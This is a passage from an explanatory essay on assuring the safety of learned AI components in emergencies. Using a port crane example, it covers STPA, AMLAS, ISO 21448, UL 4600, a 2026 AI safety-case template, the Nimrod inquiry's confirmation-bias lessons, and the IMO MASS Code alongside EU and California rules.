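| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The crane stops with the container half resting on another one |

In the 2013 incident, the unsafe command was to restore the hydraulic pressure. An engineer checking only the brake could have concluded that it worked correctly, because it released as designed. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider what happens if someone restores the pressure while a load is hanging from the crane.

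STPA is useful for rare emergencies because it doesn't require records of earlier ones. But it depends on what the analysts know. If they leave the connection between the hydraulics and the brakes out of their diagram, they will probably miss the hazard. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the terminal would need other methods to check whether it meets its target of once in 50 years.

### Methods for learned systems

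Once engineers know which hazards a learned model could contribute to, they need evidence that it is good enough. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process for building this part of a safety case while developing the model. It has six stages, which would look like this for the crane:

1. **Scope.** The engineers describe the model's job and the hazards that its mistakes could cause.
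2. **Safety requirements.** They translate those hazards into measurable requirements, such as finding 99% of people within ten metres of the load.
3. **Data.** They collect images and check that these are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the requirements.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model and record why they chose its design and settings.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished model on data that played no part in its development.
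6. **Deployment.** They connect the model to the crane and test the whole system, including its response to the model's mistakes.

The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in a car's automatic emergency brake. The example is useful to a crane builder because both systems must find a person and then stop a machine. But the sixth stage would be harder for the crane because stopping leaves a container in the air.

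*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. It does not cover a crane controller that learned by trial and error, or one that keeps learning while in use. Within its scope, AMLAS makes a shortage of emergency data easy to see, but it does not supply the missing data. In the third stage, engineers have to explain why their set of images is complete enough, which is difficult if none of them shows a fire.

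Some dangers arise even though the model meets its specification and no equipment has failed. The car industry has two standards for the two kinds of danger. ISO 26262 mainly deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with a function that works as intended but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot see through fog. It divides all scenarios into four groups:

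| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A lift in clear weather with nobody nearby | A person kneeling in fog near the load |
| Unknown | An odd shadow that nobody has considered and the model handles correctly | A situation that nobody has considered and the model gets wrong |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown groups of hazardous scenarios. They can deal with a known one by improving the model, adding a safeguard or narrowing the operating domain. To find unknown ones, they search in simulation, test in varied conditions and study incidents. In 2013, for example, the crew did not know that restoring the pressure with a load on the hook was hazardous until the container came down.

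Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so a developer has to argue indirectly that few remain. The Good-Turing estimate can help only if a terminal has a long log of events recorded under stable conditions. Under ISO 21448, the problem has a clear place in the safety case, but the developer still has to decide when to stop looking for more scenarios.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman helped to write, is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and other topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out. These lists help developers avoid forgetting something, although they contain only what their writers thought of. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and measurements during operation that can reveal when a claim was wrong. If the camera model missed three people in its first month, for instance,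 the claim that it misses one in 100 would need review. UL 4600 doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum accident rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the choice of data, the safety argument and monitoring after release. A crane builder could use much of it but would have to replace its assumptions about roads and braking with ones about hanging loads.

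### The 2026 template

Lee and colleagues propose a common structure for the safety cases of AI systems in general, not only vehicles. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs that fail in known ways. Developers often discover what an AI system can do, and how it fails, only after training it, and an update can change both.

A review of 112 studies found three common weaknesses. Many authors claim that a system is no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one is, or how large a difference would be acceptable. Many do not state how independent, recent or repeatable their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment.

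The proposal includes four patterns, which are reusable outlines for arguments. A terminal could apply them to its crane as follows:

| Pattern | Problem it addresses | Use on the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | New hazards turn up during testing | Engineers find that the model misses kneeling people, work out why, retrain it and measure the remaining risk |
| Marginal risk | Nobody knows the right answer for certain | They compare the crane with one that a driver controls |
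| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | They compare each new version with the last one |
| Threshold comparator | Several numerical limits apply | They decide in advance what to do if reducing missed people causes too many false stops |

Lee and colleagues apply the marginal-risk pattern to an office task. A government normally had two people score each bid for a contract, and a pilot project replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. On 200 artificial bids, two people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a person and the model. The researchers conclude that the new process is at least as consistent as the old one.

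The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid out of 200, so the result supports rough equality at best. The researchers had also set a limit of 5%, but it is unclear what it applied to, because they defined the extra risk as the difference between the two processes and then compared the full 2.8% with the limit. A more basic problem for a crane is that two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In smoke, a driver and a camera model might both conclude that the quay is empty.

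The pattern for changing systems has a different weakness. It requires evidence that a new version is not statistically significantly worse than the old one. In an invented example, the old and new versions of a crane's software each face six emergencies, and the old version handles all six. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would not show a significant decline unless the new version failed in at least four. With so few cases, finding no significant decline is hardly any evidence of safety, so the terminal would have to add staged emergencies and simulations.

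The template still addresses a real problem, because developers who use it must state their basis for comparison, their limits and the changes that require new evidence. It has not yet been tested on a machine that can injure someone, which would be a harder test.

### The Nimrod and the search for agreeable evidence

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

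*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting something they already believed.

Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and overlook evidence against it. Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. Engineers using STPA look for ways a crane could hurt someone, whereas engineers writing a safety case set out to explain why it will not. An engineer who wants to finish the crane's safety case might add another 10,000 images from clear days, which are easy to get and will probably improve the average result, and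 never look for images of smoke.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Another danger is the "paperwork culture" described in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

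Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and reject some of this criticism, such as the idea that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a method to counter confirmation bias, as well as the habits of adding the argument after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork. It also quotes Haddon-Cave's advice that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

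One remedy is to make the authors write down their own doubts and answer them. For the crane, an entry might look like this:

- **Doubt:** the camera model may miss firefighters in smoke, and firefighters have no tags.
- **Answer:** the crane sets down its load and cuts the power to its motors before the fire crew enters.
- **What remains:** the terminal has practised this four times, always with the main power on and never in smoke.
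- **What would change the decision:** a drill in which the crane takes longer to set down its load than the fire crew takes to arrive.

A manager can see from this entry what the next drill should test. If the case contained only the claim that the crane is safe in a fire, the manager might never learn that nobody had tested the crane without power.

The other remedy is independent review. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. A reviewer needs access to the raw test results and the authority to withhold approval. It would also help to ask one reviewer to write the strongest possible case that the crane will hurt someone. Any points the terminal could not answer with evidence would show where its own case was weak.

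Some techniques calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, so a manager could approve the crane if the figure exceeded, say, 95%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example in which the calculation produces a plausible number, rather than a controlled experiment. A manager should therefore be suspicious of a single confidence figure for a whole safety case, even if good statistics support some claims inside it, such as the strength of a brake.

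Regulators have no proven alternative to safety cases. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether most safety activities, including checklists and hazard analysis, work and justify their cost. A safety case at least gives critics something specific to challenge, provided they are allowed to read it.

### The new code for ships with little or no crew

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which deals directly with emergencies on automated ships. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July but is not yet mandatory, so nearly all of its provisions set out what owners "should" do. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032, according to *New international framework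 will regulate ships* (2026).

The Code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. To get a certificate, the owner or builder describes how the ship will operate, assesses the risks, and agrees on the evaluation criteria and a test plan with the maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered. The plan should cover unexpected inputs and the ship's response to faults. Simulation may supplement full-scale tests but not replace them. STPA is one of the methods the Code suggests for assessing risk.

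**Degraded states.** The Code distinguishes between the operating domain of a single system, such as the automatic lookout, and the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. This leads to a series of responses:

| Situation | Response | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| One system leaves its operating domain, but the ship as a whole can still operate safely | The ship continues in a degraded state | Glare blinds a camera, but the radar and other cameras still work |
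| The whole ship can no longer stay within its safe conditions | It enters a fallback state that its designers chose in advance | It loses contact with the shore and anchors in a waiting area |
| The fallback state is not enough | The operator starts a contingency plan | The anchor drags, and the operator calls a tug |

Designers should be able to test each of the ship's fallback responses, and the resulting fallback state should not create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which covers at least some common-cause failures.

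Each automated system should be able to detect whether it is within its operating domain. This is hard for a learned lookout. A wind gauge can show that the wind is too strong, but the runway experiment showed that monitors can easily miss a model's mistakes or reject good results. The Code does not specify how often such a check may fail.

If a fire breaks out in a compartment with equipment that controls the ship, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state. A fire in any other single compartment should not cause a loss of control or require a fallback state. The ship needs separate means of detecting and confirming a fire, so that the response does not depend on a single faulty sensor. Remote staff should be able to locate the fire, track the smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces, and operate the extinguishing systems. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a second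 one should sound throughout the ship and at the control stations.

These requirements would help with the first three of the four tasks: noticing the fire, choosing a response and carrying it out. They are less clear about what happens if the fire spreads, because the specific rules about keeping control cover a fire in one compartment. For a larger fire, the owner has to rely on the general rules for contingency plans and on outside firefighters, who may be days away if the ship is in mid-ocean. On a conventional ship, the crew could try to cool the walls of the next compartment with hoses.

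Under the Code, the master of an automated ship still has a duty to help people in distress. Each ship should have its own plan for doing so. Its rescue equipment should be safe to use with or without a crew, and survivors need shelter, information and a way to talk to the remote staff.

The Code leaves open how much help a ship without a crew must be able to give. It sets no minimum for the number of people the ship can rescue, the height of the waves or the condition of the survivors. Someone strong and uninjured might climb a ladder from the water, but an unconscious person cannot. An owner could presumably meet the requirement for a plan with equipment that works only for people who can help themselves.

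Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene. The master may work in a remote operations centre on shore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment, and each should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. In an emergency, the master and other designated staff should be able to take control until it is over.

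If anyone is on board, the master should be on board too. Read literally, this rule would apply as soon as a crewless ship picked up survivors, but the chapter on rescue expects survivors to communicate with staff on shore. The mandatory version will need to resolve this conflict.

The Code also does not limit how many ships one master or remote operator may be responsible for. Each ship needs an approved minimum staffing level, a centre with several ships needs an approved plan for sharing the work, and adding a second ship may require a new review. These controls are sensible, but their effect depends on what each national authority accepts. Under the Code, staff are expected always to be ready to take over automated functions without risk to the task. Bainbridge's work gives good reasons to doubt that people can do this after long periods of watching, and a storm could require one operator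 to do it for several ships at once.

Other important terms are just as open to interpretation. The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is "neither … negligible nor tolerable", which is circular. It also gives no accident rate for a conventional ship, so one country might approve a ship that another would reject. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in many AI safety cases, which compare the system with a baseline that nobody has measured.

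The Code has a chapter on software but no separate requirements for training data or learned models. Software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decisions, which is much harder to show for a large neural network than for a programmed autopilot. Updates that may affect a system's stability can trigger another survey. A national authority would have to decide whether retraining the lookout model counts as such an update. IMO plans to gather experience before it writes the mandatory version, so reports of how ships handled real degraded states would be especially valuable.

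### Cranes, grids, aircraft, trains and cars

A quay crane is not a ship, so the MASS Code does not apply to it. In other sectors, the rules ask different things about emergencies, and they also differ in who checks the answers:

| Rules | Status | Requirements for emergencies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Machines generally need an emergency stop, and losing or regaining power must not create danger | An outside body, for some safety functions that use machine learning |
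| EU AI Act, for safety components of critical infrastructure | Duties postponed to December 2027 | Systems must withstand errors and faults, and people must be able to halt them in a safe state | Normally the provider itself |
| European proposals for machine learning in aviation | Not yet binding | Developers define an operating domain and show how the system behaves at its edges | The aviation regulator |
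| European railway standards | In use | The safety case must cover the effects of faults and operation under degraded conditions | An independent assessor |
| California's rules for driverless vehicles | New duties since 2026 | Companies must respond quickly to emergency officials and keep cars out of emergency areas | State regulators |

The Machinery Regulation is the closest fit for a crane. Its rule on power addresses the danger in the 2013 incident, because it covers the return of power as well as its loss and requires that a machine not drop what it is holding. The regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This requirement clearly covers a camera model that keeps learning on the quay, but it is debatable whether it covers a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, even though such a model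 can miss a firefighter just as easily.

The AI Act's category for critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It could therefore include a learned safety component in a power grid, but it does not list seaports. The duty to let people halt the system suits a machine that is safe when stopped. Switching off a power grid's supply is not safe, so the provider would have to show what takes over when somebody halts the learned controller. The provider can usually carry out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to challenge its reasoning before the system goes into use. The Nimrod's history suggests that this is a significant gap.

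Aviation regulators have proceeded gradually. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes the first usable guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which covered systems that assist a person. EASA has since extended its guidance to systems that share tasks with people. The guidance still doesn't cover a learned system that would handle an emergency alone, such as a learned equivalent of Autoland, which landed the King Air in Colorado. Developers of such a system would need to show that it could cope after the person it was assisting had stopped responding.

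Railways have the longest experience with safety cases among these sectors. Hobbs notes that EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, has required them for many years. European rules also let a railway justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one that has already proved safe in use. This works well for a new version of a programmed signalling system, but the first learned system to watch the track for obstacles would have no similar system to compare it with, so its developers would have to estimate the risk directly. EN 50128, a railway software standard from 2011, advised against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software.

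California's new requirements are the most concrete, and they respond to problems that San Francisco's emergency services had reported. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Dispatchers waited far longer than that for Waymo during the 2025 blackout. When officials mark off an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The state can also suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

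A regulator can measure whether a company answers calls within 30 seconds, but has no such measure for "transparent and explainable". However, a company could meet that limit for a year of ordinary days and still fail in the next blackout, when dozens of calls arrive together. Directing a car to leave an area within two minutes also achieves nothing if the car is waiting for a remote operator's answer at a traffic light that has lost power. The company would need separate evidence that its cars can get out of the way when the network is overloaded and the staff are busy.
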